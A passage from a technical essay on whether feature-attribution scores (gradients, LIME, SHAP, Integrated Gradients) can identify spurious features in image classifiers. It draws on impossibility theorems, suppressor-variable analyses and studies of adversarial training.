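The gradients of this function are 1.10 for shape and 1.73 for colour. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley rule give scores with the same absolute values as these gradients. A tau of 1.4 flags colour but not shape, which is correct if the labels came from shape and wrong if they came from colour. A tau below 1.10 flags both features, and one above 1.73 flags neither.

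Adding the other two conditions of the LIME rule doesn't help it distinguish the two histories, whatever the values of epsilon and delta. The classifier and the images are the same under both histories, so the gradients and the variance of the scores across altered copies are also the same.

Lin and colleagues' general theorem rests on the fact that a joint distribution can be split into steps in any order. Write $X_v$ for the genuine features and $X_s$ for the spurious ones. Then

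$$P(X_v,X_s,Y)=P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s)$$

Read as a recipe, the right-hand side draws the spurious features first, then a label that depends on them, then the genuine features to fit both. The data come out the same, but the features that used to be spurious are now the causes of the label. (If there are several genuine features, the proof demotes only one of them and keeps the rest as causes alongside the old spurious ones.)

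The theorem doesn't make the second history plausible. For the duck photographs, the lake would determine the label and a duck would then appear to match. People reject this because of what they know about ducks and photographers, which the pixels and labels don't contain. Lin and colleagues accept that methods can succeed by relying on assumptions of this kind, but ask researchers to state them openly.

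They also tested what happens when the assumption is wrong. In CMNIST, a standard coloured-digit dataset, the labels come from shape. They built a counterpart, MCOLOR, in which the labels come from colour. In the test images, the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time, so a network that depended on it would do worse than guessing. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | Knows the environments | CMNIST (colour is spurious) | MCOLOR (shape is spurious) |
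|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the genuine feature only | no | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| Ordinary | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Learning from failure (LfF) | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |

EIIL first trains an ordinary network, then infers environments by assuming that this network relied on the spurious feature. On CMNIST the assumption is true, and EIIL does about as well as a method that knows the environments. On MCOLOR the ordinary network mostly used colour, which was the relevant feature, so EIIL taught the next network to avoid it. Treating a high attribution score as a warning sign similarly assumes that whatever the network uses most is suspect.

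### What breaks the tie

Keeping the data from the two environments separate is enough to tell whether the labels came from shape or colour. If they came from shape, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour's agreement rises from 80% to 90%. If they came from colour, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both, while shape's agreement falls from 80% to 70%. IRM uses this difference by looking for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment.

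Often nobody recorded the environments. Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, then uses auxiliary information, such as the time or place of each photograph. It learns to split the data by this information in whatever way makes the network's features look most unstable, and trains the network to avoid features that such a split exposes. For this to work, two conditions must hold:

1. Once the genuine features are known, the split must reveal nothing more about the label.
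2. For each spurious feature, some split must change how well it predicts the label.

Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions suffice under further technical assumptions, and that ZIN can select the wrong features if either condition fails. Splitting the data by the labels, or by the images and labels together, violates the first condition, so researchers cannot create the missing environments from the dataset itself.

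In an experiment on CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, networks learned to recognise smiling from training data in which smiling was correlated with gender. Ordinary training reached 47.58% accuracy in the worst test environment. ZIN reached 47.62% with one annotated attribute as auxiliary information, 63.47% with four and 67.27% with seven. The seven attributes included "young" and "eyeglasses", but not gender. IRM, with environments built from the gender labels, reached 75.03%.

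Someone still has to choose the auxiliary variable. Whether it meets the first condition depends on its causal relation to the label, which Lin and colleagues expect people to judge from prior knowledge. For classifying land cover from satellite data, climate measurements were a doubtful choice because they help predict the land cover directly. ZIN's accuracy on Africa, which was not in the training data, was 62.50% with climate as the auxiliary variable and 66.06% with location.

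The same reasoning applies to reference models such as the ResNet-50 in the LIME rule. If the reference model learned from the same photographs as the first network, it adds no information about which history is true, so whether the two models agree can't settle the question. A reference model trained on photographs taken elsewhere might settle it, because those photographs provide evidence from a second environment. Without such evidence, a person has to decide which history is true.

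### Features that help without predicting the label

A feature that is neither core nor spurious can also get a high score. For example, a classifier might separate pale ducks from dark ones by the brightness of their plumage in photographs, which depends on both the bird's colour and the light. The sky is equally bright behind both kinds of duck, so its brightness alone doesn't help predict the label. But it indicates how strong the light was, so subtracting it from the plumage's brightness gives a better estimate of the bird's colour. The sky is a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the label that helps a model cancel noise in another feature.

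Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how common attribution methods score such a feature. Their model has two inputs and a label $y$ that is −1 or 1 with equal probability:

$$x_1 = y+\eta_1,\qquad x_2=\eta_2$$

The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are Gaussian with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The variable $x_1$ represents the plumage and $x_2$ represents the sky.

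For data of this form, the most accurate classifier is linear. Its weights are proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance matrix times the difference between the two class averages, which is $(2, 0)$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\w_2\end{pmatrix}\;\propto\;\begin{pmatrix}s_2^2&-c\,s_1s_2\\-c\,s_1s_2&s_1^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\;\propto\;\begin{pmatrix}s_2^2\\-c\,s_1s_2\end{pmatrix}$$

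Dividing the second entry by the first gives

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise terms are uncorrelated. With $s_1^2=0.8$, $s_2^2=0.5$ and $c=0.8$, the ratio of the sky's weight to the plumage's is −1.01. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the weights are 0.70 for the plumage and −0.71 for the sky, so the feature unrelated to the label gets the weight with the larger magnitude. The gap is much wider with $s_1^2=1$, $s_2^2=0.15$ and $c=-0.8$, which give weights of 0.44 for the plumage and 0.90 for the sky.

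For a linear classifier the gradient is the weight, so the gradient method gives the sky a score of −0.71. LIME's coefficients are approximately proportional to the weights. SHAP, in the common version that treats features as independent, multiplies the weight by the feature's distance from its average, and Integrated Gradients multiplies it by the distance from the baseline. All four methods therefore give the sky a non-zero score in almost every photograph. Keeping only the top-ranked feature would make matters worse here, because the suppressor ranks first.

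A few methods do give the suppressor exactly zero. The simplest is the activation pattern, which scores a feature by its covariance with the classifier's output instead of by its weight. For the sky this is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_2,\,w_1x_1+w_2x_2)=w_1\,c\,s_1s_2+w_2\,s_2^2\approx0.703\times0.506-0.711\times0.5=0$$

The classifier subtracts out the light, so its output no longer varies with the light and the covariance between them is zero. The other methods that pass also use the statistics of the training data. For example, the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) measures how much the average output varies with the value of one feature. The methods that fail mostly use the classifier and a single input.

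This problem is linear and has only two features, and Wilming and colleagues don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the label. But the failure occurs even though the classifier is the best possible and there are no nonlinear effects that an explanation could fail to capture.

### Whether a high score on a suppressor is a mistake

A defender of the scores can reply that the classifier does use the sky. It gets about 97% of cases right with both features, but could get at most about 87% right with the plumage alone. Hiding the sky changes the output, so a score of 0.71 is faithful to the model.

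This reply is correct but incomplete. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) also distinguish importance as influence on the model's decision from importance as a statistical relation to the label. A suppressor influences the decision but has no statistical relation to the label, and they worry that people who see its influence will infer such a relation. In their example, the normal level of a disease marker differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the sex-specific baseline, and a clinician who sees a high score for sex may conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

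If a rule with threshold tau flags the sky, the flag is right in the narrow sense that the sky has nothing to do with the label. But masking the sky would lower accuracy by ten percentage points, and the network's use of it may be sound in new places, as long as light affects sky and plumage in the same way there. If the two noise terms became uncorrelated, say because the photographers started using a flash, the classifier's accuracy would fall to about 81%, which is worse than using the plumage alone. The sky's score would not change, because it comes from weights learned under the old conditions.

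Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give an even simpler example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, in which $x_1=y-x_2$ and the model outputs $x_1+x_2$, which always equals $y$. If $x_2$ naturally rises from 2 to 5 while $y$ stays the same, $x_1$ falls by 3 and the output does not change. If someone edits the data file and raises only $x_2$, the output rises by 3. The model therefore depends on $x_2$ only under the second kind of change, and Haufe and colleagues doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning here. Tests that grey out one region of a photograph also make the second kind of change, so they show how the network responds to an edited picture, which may not be how it responds to a different scene.

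They conclude that researchers should define their problems before inventing methods. They want each paper to state what its explanations are for and what would make one correct, then check the method by proof and on data where the right answer is known. They criticize Ribeiro and colleagues for never defining which features LIME should highlight, so that "important" came to mean whatever the algorithm highlighted. They regard the usual axioms as sanity checks that don't define correctness.

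The statistical association property, proposed as a first formal criterion, allows a method to give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. The gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all lack this property. A method that had it would usefully give suppressors a score of zero, but it still might not distinguish spurious features from relevant ones. The lake and the duck's head are both associated with the label "duck", so the method could give high scores to both.

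The criterion also has difficulty with features that matter only in combination. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a label that is the product of two independent features. If each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, either one alone gives no information about the label, but together they determine it. (The paper prints the example with values 0 and 1, for which it fails.) A measure that considers one feature at a time gives both a score of zero, even though a classifier needs both to predict the label better than chance. Methods that consider features in combination detect their relevance, but also assign importance to suppressors.

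### Adding causal knowledge to the scores

Martin and Haufe try to keep the combinations and lose the suppressors. Their running example is a blood glucose test taken by a patient who ignored the instruction to skip breakfast:

$$G = 85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

$G$ is the glucose reading, $C$ is the carbohydrates eaten at breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. For a patient with a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99% after 20 units of carbohydrate, about 21% after 60, and under 0.1% after 100, because a large breakfast already explains the reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, and a careless reader might conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

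The trouble arises because glucose is a common effect of breakfast and disease. Learning the value of a common effect makes its causes informative about each other, even if they are independent. Martin and Haufe's remedy changes how the other features enter the calculation. Where the ordinary Shapley value conditions on their observed values, cc-Shapley imagines that someone has set them by intervention, which causal theory writes as "do":

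$$I_{\mathrm{do}(S)}(X_j)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,\mathrm{do}(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(S)]$$

Here $S$ is a set of other features, and the final score is the usual Shapley average of this quantity over all such sets. If someone sets the glucose level by hand, it no longer depends on breakfast or disease, so breakfast gives no information about diabetes and scores zero. Knowing about breakfast still makes the glucose reading more informative, and this benefit now counts towards glucose's score. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature always scores zero if no open path connects it to the label in the causal graph, the diagram of what causes what.

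This is far from a usable method for image classifiers. It requires the causal graph and two fitted models for every pairing of a feature with a set of other features. With only 20 features, each feature has more than 500,000 such sets. The method also assumes that a variable means the same thing throughout the data, which Martin and Haufe say is typically untrue of images.

cc-Shapley also can't show whether a given network depends on the lake, because its formula contains the label $Y$ but no particular classifier. It describes only how features relate to the label in the data. It also wouldn't give every spurious feature a score of zero. For example, a hospital's tag on a knee radiograph is associated with arthritis through the choice of hospital, and that path stays open. Anyone who has drawn the causal graph can see without computing a score that the tag is not part of the disease.

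### When scores can't reveal whether the model reacts

The results so far concern whether a classifier *should* use a feature. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) address the seemingly easier question of whether it *does*. They formalize spurious feature identification by starting with a feature already suspected of being spurious, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The task is to tell from the scores whether the model's output stays constant when the feature changes within some range, or changes by at least a certain amount.

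Their theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness, the adding-up property of Integrated Gradients, and linearity. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem therefore applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients, but not to LIME or the plain gradient.

There are also two assumptions about the setting. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes in question, as an all-black image usually does. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the photograph with a wide choice of simple, piecewise linear behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

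A function with a single feature is enough to show why the scores fail. Completeness requires that feature's score to equal the function's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. The table gives this score for four functions at $x=2$ with a baseline of 0.

| Function | Score | Slope at $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x/2$ | 1 | ½ |
| $\lvert x-1\rvert$ | 0 | 1 |
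| constant | 0 | 0 |

The first two functions have the same score, but only the second reacts to small changes in $x$. The last two score zero, yet one of them reacts more strongly than any other function in the table. By linearity, the same holds for models with many features, since a model can add one of these functions to whatever it computes from the other pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any behaviour near the photograph and any score, some model in the class has both.

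So no rule for flagging features based on such scores has a useful guarantee, whatever the value of tau. A rule's guaranteed detection rate is the lowest rate at which it flags the feature among models that react to that feature, and its worst false alarm rate is the highest rate at which it flags the feature among models that don't. By the theorem, the guaranteed detection rate can never exceed the worst false alarm rate. A rule that ignores the model and flags 30% of features at random already makes the two rates equal, at 30% each.

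This is a worst-case result, so it may not apply to real networks, which aren't chosen by an adversary. One of Bilodeau and colleagues' two responses to this concern is a calculation for a very simple family of models, $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. Under their conditions on the baseline, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope for 25% to 50% of the models.

The other is an experiment that comes close to testing the tau condition directly. They trained ten convolutional networks on each of three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and took 20 test images and a sample of ten pixels. They moved each pixel's value up and down by up to 10% of its range and recorded how much the output varied. A pixel counted as one the network reacts to if this variation exceeded the 80th percentile of a comparison set. They then flagged pixels whose absolute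 score exceeded a threshold, trying 40 thresholds. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) were all near chance, although the last three sometimes did much better than chance on tabular data.

The experiment is a hard and perhaps unfair test of the methods. A single pixel hardly affects a photograph, and the LIME variant added noise to pixels instead of hiding superpixels. Someone checking whether a classifier relies on a lake also doesn't need to know whether it relies on one pixel of the lake.

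A similar reservation applies to the theorem, which depends on the gap between small changes near the photograph and a baseline further away. Removing the lake is a large change, and the score of 1 for the flat function correctly measures its effect. In a model that only adds up separate functions, a complete and linear score measures exactly the effect of moving a feature to a fixed baseline. Interactions make the score less accurate. In the duck photograph, the water's Shapley value was 0.52, while covering the water lowered the output by 0.4. That error is moderate, and the score is still far better than a guess. The theorem therefore refutes the use of these scores to predict how a network reacts to modest changes, but it is a weaker objection to using them as rough estimates of the effect of removal.

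Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient succeeds for very small changes. This follows almost directly from the gradient's definition, and it doesn't help decide whether the feature should matter.

Checking one attribution method against another may add little evidence. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that the usual axioms, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar attributions. Two methods built on the same axioms can therefore agree because of those axioms and fail in the same cases.

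Retraining the network can also change which of two strongly correlated features scores higher, a problem that *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses. Suppose two equally accurate networks learned from the same photographs, but one relies more on the duck's head and the other more on the water. A ranking that is faithful to each network must put the head first for one and the water first for the other, but a ranking that is stable across equally good networks must be the same for both. A ranking can meet both requirements only by leaving the pair unranked. A tau between the two scores would flag the water in the first network and the head in the second.

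### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues leave open two ways to identify spurious features despite their theorem. First, real training may produce networks with more structure than the theorem assumes. A method that exploited this structure could have guarantees, but nobody has yet specified what structure would be enough. Second, researchers can query the model repeatedly instead of using scores, changing the suspect feature and observing the output.

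They calculate how many queries this takes. Suppose the output can't change faster than a rate $L$ as the feature changes. Let $r$ be the range of changes to test and $m$ the smallest change in output that matters. If $n$ random values of the feature go through the model, the probability of detecting a reaction is at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2m}{Lr}\right)^n$$

and there are no false alarms. With $L=1$, a range of 5% and a smallest relevant change of 1%, the fraction is 0.4, so five queries detect a reaction to a single feature with a probability of 92%. But the number grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%.

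A lake covers thousands of pixels, so this kind of blind search is infeasible. Someone who already suspects the lake can replace all of it at once with grass or sand, and a few such pictures may show that the classifier relies heavily on it. A few pictures can be enough because the person already knows which pixels form the lake and what could plausibly be there instead.

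## Whether large input gradients mark spurious features

The second condition of the LIME rule flags any feature whose sensitivity, the absolute size of its input gradient, exceeds epsilon, so nobody has to suspect the lake in advance. This is a reasonable approach because small changes to high-gradient pixels can change the output, which attackers exploit. A change too small to see doesn't alter whether the image shows a duck, so if it changes the network's output a lot, the network seems to depend on something other than the duck.

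Adversarial training appears to support the view that large input gradients mark spurious features, but *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that it often pushes networks towards spurious features. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in the input, and its gradient maps often look cleaner afterwards, tracing the object instead of scattering over the picture. The paper describes a prevailing argument that networks are vulnerable to attack because they focus on spurious correlations. If that fully explained the vulnerability, large gradients would point to spurious features, and flattening them would push the network towards core features instead.

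### A decisive feature with almost no gradient

Suppose $x$ measures how much water a photograph contains, from 0 to 1, and a classifier returns $f(x)=\tanh(10x)$, which rises steeply from 0 and levels off at 1. The gradient of $f$ is $10\,(1-\tanh^2(10x))$.

| Water, $x$ | Output | Gradient | Fall in output if the water is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 4.2 | 0.76 |
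| 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.0018 | 0.9999 |
| 1 | 1.0000 | 0.00000008 | 1.0000 |

In the last photograph, the output depends entirely on the water, but it passes with any epsilon above 0.00000008. The gradient is largest in the photograph with no water.

This kind of saturation is common. Many two-class classifiers convert a raw score into a probability $p$ with the logistic function, which multiplies every gradient by $p(1-p)$. That factor is 0.25 when $p=0.5$ and about 0.001 when $p=0.999$, so when a prediction is confident, the classifier looks insensitive to every feature, core or spurious.

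Integrated Gradients gives the water in the last photograph a score of about 1. But Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, point out that well-known methods designed to cope with saturation do worse than the plain gradient on basic checks, such as whether randomising the network's weights changes the heatmap.

### A core feature with a large gradient

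The opposite error is just as easy to construct, because a feature with a small numerical range needs a large weight to have much influence. Suppose a linear classifier separates photographs with a duck ($y=1$) from photographs without one ($y=-1$) using two measurements. The blueness of the background, $x_1$, averages 1 with a duck and −1 without, with a standard deviation of 1. The fine barring of the plumage, $x_2$, averages 0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two vary independently within each class, the most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance:

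$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1}\,x_1+\frac{0.2}{0.01}\,x_2=x_1+20\,x_2$$

An epsilon of 10 wrongly flags the barring, a core feature, as spurious and misses the water, which is spurious. The gradients also exaggerate how much more the classifier relies on the barring than on the water. The barring's gradient is twenty times the water's, but the classifier relies on the barring only four times as much: in a typical duck photograph, setting the barring to zero lowers the score by 4, and setting the water to zero lowers it by 1.

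The barring is nevertheless easy to attack. Someone who can shift each measurement by 0.25 turns its average in duck photographs from 0.2 to −0.05, so that it now points to the wrong label, while the water keeps three quarters of its average. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a feature like this useful but non-robust. In their definitions a feature is any function $g$ of the image, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change $\xi$ that an attacker may make:

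$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,g(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\xi}\,y\,g(x+\xi)\Bigr]\ge\gamma>0$$

The scaling makes the definitions independent of the feature's units, but the epsilon condition has no such scaling.

Ilyas and colleagues then asked whether real photographs contain many features of this kind. They took a training image, say of a dog, changed it slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled the altered image "cat". To a person it looks like a mislabelled dog. They built a whole training set this way, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

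| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with a random target label | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with a target label fixed by the original class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing because its visible features predict the wrong class. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats. The network can reach 43.7% only by using what the alterations added. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that with random labels, a small part of the accuracy may come from visible features that leaked into the alterations.

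A large gradient can belong to a pattern that predicts the label well in new photographs, but it may not. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran's demonstration of adversarial changes from which no network can learn anything useful, which suggests that some sensitivity is a fault in the network.

### Whether invisible features are spurious

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper on these experiments, argues against calling a pattern spurious just because people can't see it. It argues that such patterns are useful for predicting labels beyond one training set, and that people may fail to recognise them because human vision is less acute or because the patterns are spread across the whole image.

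Whether a feature is core or spurious in Singla and Feizi's sense doesn't depend on whether people can see it. A texture too fine to see is core if it belongs to the duck's feathers and spurious if it belongs to the water. The relabelling experiment can't distinguish core features from spurious ones, because the alterations may change any pixel. It also can't show that the patterns would still predict the label at a new location, because the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs.

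Some evidence suggests that the alterations contain many background features. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) repeats the idea with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the training images, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Networks trained on adversarial alterations alone focused on the backgrounds. Networks trained on larger, more realistic alterations focused on the birds, and their accuracy on the worst group was 12% higher than with ordinary training. Non-robust features therefore seem to be a mixture of spurious and relevant ones, at least on Waterbirds.

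Ilyas and colleagues also offer an explanation of the cleaner gradient maps. They analyse two classes with normally distributed features and an attacker limited by Euclidean length. Adversarial training leaves the class averages alone but makes the network behave as if each feature varied more than it does. For independent features with variance $s^2$, the inflated variance is

$$s_r^2=\frac{s^2}{2}+\frac1\lambda+\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{\lambda}+\frac{s^4}{4}}$$

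where $\lambda$ gets smaller as the attack size grows. With $\lambda=10$, the variance of the water rises from 1 to about 1.19, and that of the barring from 0.01 to about 0.14. The weights change from 1 and 20 to about 0.84 and 1.46.

The average photograph with a duck differs from the average photograph without one by (2, 0.4), mostly in the water. Adversarial training reduces the angle between the gradient and this difference from 76 to 49 degrees. A gradient map looks more sensible to people when it aligns with the visible difference between the classes, which fits the observation that robust networks have cleaner gradients. In this example, though, the map became cleaner because training shifted the classifier's weight from the duck to the water.

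### Why resisting attacks can favour spurious features

Moayeri and colleagues study the same shift in a model where ordinary training would never use a spurious feature. The quantity to predict depends only on the core features, plus noise:

$$Y=\langle X,\theta^*\rangle+W$$

Here $\theta^*$ is zero for every spurious feature, though the spurious features correlate with the core ones. With unlimited data, ordinary training finds $\theta^*$. Adversarial training instead minimises the squared error after an attack of size $a$. For a linear model with weights $\theta$, the worst attack increases the absolute error by exactly $a\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, and for normally distributed data the expected loss becomes

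$$L(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\bigl(c_1\,\sigma_\theta+a\lVert\theta\rVert_q\bigr)^2$$

where $\sigma_\theta$ is the typical size of the error without an attack, $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $c_2=1-c_1^2$. The loss therefore rewards small weights as well as accurate predictions, and how it measures "small" depends on the attacker's limit. If the total change over all inputs is limited (an $\ell_1$ limit), the norm is the largest weight. If the Euclidean length is limited ($\ell_2$), it is the root of the sum of squares. If the change to each input is limited ($\ell_\infty$, as in FGSM), it is the sum of the absolute weights.

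In an extreme case, the spurious feature is an exact copy of a single core feature, so several sets of weights give identical predictions. The table shows the norm the attacker can exploit.

| Weights (core, spurious) | $\ell_1$ limit | $\ell_2$ limit | $\ell_\infty$ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (½, ½) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

Under the first two limits, splitting the weight makes the model harder to attack, because an attacker with a fixed budget has to spread it over more features. The model then uses both kinds of feature, which Moayeri and colleagues describe as the equilibrium of a game. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, splitting the weight doesn't make the model harder to attack, because the attacker can change every feature at once by as much as it could change one.

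The $\ell_\infty$ result depends on the scale of the features. If the spurious copy takes values three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on it gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and the norm falls from 1 to ⅓. The best robust model then ignores the core feature. In general, the best robust model favors the spurious feature when changes large enough to spoil the core feature are too small to spoil the spurious one.

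Real spurious features are imperfect copies, so a model loses some accuracy by using them, and it loses more as larger attacks increase its reliance on them. Moayeri and colleagues showed this numerically for two core and three spurious features, measuring reliance by the spurious features' share of the squared weights. The share rose with the attack size under both the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ limits. Under the $\ell_1$ limit, it levels off at the proportion of features that are spurious, which would be 60% here. When they then disturbed the correlation between core and spurious features, performance consistently dropped more for a model trained on all five features than for one trained on the core features alone.

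The epsilon test is misleading here. In the table above, $\ell_2$ adversarial training moves the weights from (1, 0) to (½, ½). With epsilon at 0.7, the test flags the core feature before training and nothing afterwards, so the model appears to have stopped using a spurious feature when it has just started using one. The gradient penalty in the LIME rule can also push a model towards a spurious feature. If the penalty applies to the barring, which exceeded epsilon, but not to the water, which didn't, retraining can lower the penalty by shifting weight to the water.

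### Twenty adversarially trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether real networks behave like the linear model by comparing 20 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, all of them ResNet-18s or ResNet-50s. The 20 had been trained on ImageNet at five attack sizes under each of the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ limits.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the ResNet-50's accuracy was 75.80% without adversarial training and 56.13% at the largest $\ell_2$ attack size. A further drop on unusual photographs might just reflect a worse network, so ImageNet-C served as a control. Its noise and blur damage object and background alike, whereas ObjectNet consists of photographs that workers took of household objects in their own homes, against new backgrounds and from new angles. On ImageNet-C, the adversarially trained networks kept about the same fraction of their ordinary accuracy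 as the standard networks did. On ObjectNet, where the usual context was missing, they kept a smaller fraction than the standard networks.

Two more benchmarks mark the relevant regions of each image, so Moayeri and colleagues could add noise to the object or to the rest and compare the drops in accuracy. On RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, sensitivity to the object relative to the background fell as the attack size grew, under both limits. On Salient ImageNet-1M, with all 1,000 classes, it fell for the $\ell_2$ networks but not for the $\ell_\infty$ ones. The team suspects that the scale condition explains this difference. With 1,000 finely divided classes, a small change may be enough to make one class's background resemble another's, so backgrounds would no longer have the advantage of scale. They didn't measure the scale of real backgrounds to check this.

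The clearest measurements come from two datasets with swapped backgrounds. ImageNet-9 has one set of images with objects on backgrounds from other images of the same class, and another with the same objects on backgrounds from random classes. The difference in a classifier's accuracy between the two sets, called the background gap, directly measures how much the classifier relies on the background.

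- **ImageNet-9.** Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks had a larger gap than the ordinary network, as did five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. For the ResNet-50 with the largest $\ell_2$ attack size, random backgrounds removed 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.
- **Waterbirds.** Accuracy fell further between matching and mismatched backgrounds for all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks than for the ordinary ones. Here Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the final layer, so the result concerns the features that adversarial training had left available, not a network trained on Waterbirds from the start.

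The $\ell_2$ evidence is strong, and it held up on wider ResNets and five other network designs. The $\ell_\infty$ evidence is almost evenly split. Some $\ell_\infty$ networks even relied on backgrounds less than ordinary ones, and Moayeri and colleagues say their theory doesn't explain why. The LIME rule trains on FGSM images, which puts it in the $\ell_\infty$ group, so these results can't be used to predict whether its refined networks depend on backgrounds more or less than before.

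A smaller experiment shows that a spurious feature can protect a network from attacks. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 photographs red in five classes and green in the other five, and varied how many images were exceptions to this rule. They then attacked ordinarily trained networks on test images with the same tints. Networks were more accurate under attack when the tint was more reliable, and this gain in accuracy was up to four times as large as on unattacked images.

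The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25 at every pixel. An attacker limited to 8/255 per value, the largest $\ell_\infty$ attack size in the main tests, can undo only about an eighth of that. A network could detect the tint by averaging the 1,024 values in the channel, which gives each value a gradient of about 0.001. A gradient test would therefore be unlikely to find the tint, even though it is plainly spurious and could determine the label.

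### Conditions under which robustness helps

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) study when adversarial changes to the training data improve rather than worsen a linear classifier's performance on data without the spurious correlation. They train one classifier, use its gradients to alter the training data, and train a second classifier on the altered data. The core feature always matches the label, and the spurious feature matches it with an adjustable probability. They also vary each feature's separability, which is the distance between its two class averages relative to its spread.

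Under the $\ell_2$ limit, the harm persists. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the altered data improve the second classifier across a broad range of separability if the spurious correlation is moderate. If the correlation is very strong, they help only when the core feature is more separable than the spurious one. Simulations agreed with the calculations, including those of standard adversarial training, which alters the data at every step.

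This may explain some of the $\ell_\infty$ networks that surprised Moayeri and colleagues, but the evidence comes only from synthetic data and linear classifiers. Wang, Pan and Wang also fix the spread of every feature at 1 in the cases they plot, so a more separable feature always has a larger scale. Part of their finding may therefore be the earlier scale condition in another form. They concede that separability is hard to measure in real images, so an engineer has no easy way to tell which case applies.

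Reliance on spurious features may depend more on the training data than on the training method, according to a finding cited in *Corner Cases* (2025), a study of how object size and position affect ImageNet networks.

### Gradients that highlight the wrong place

So far, the gradient has accurately described how the network reacts to small changes, and the problems have come from what people infer from it. Shah and colleagues test one such inference, that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the network's predictions.

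Their test, DiffROAR, ranks the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient. One copy of the dataset keeps only the top $k$ per cent of the pixels in each image, and another keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent, with the rest blacked out. They train a new network on each copy and compare:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top }k)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k)$$

Retraining the network on masked images avoids testing it on a kind of image it has never seen. A positive score means that high-gradient pixels carry more information about the label than low-gradient pixels do. A random ranking of pixels would score zero on average.

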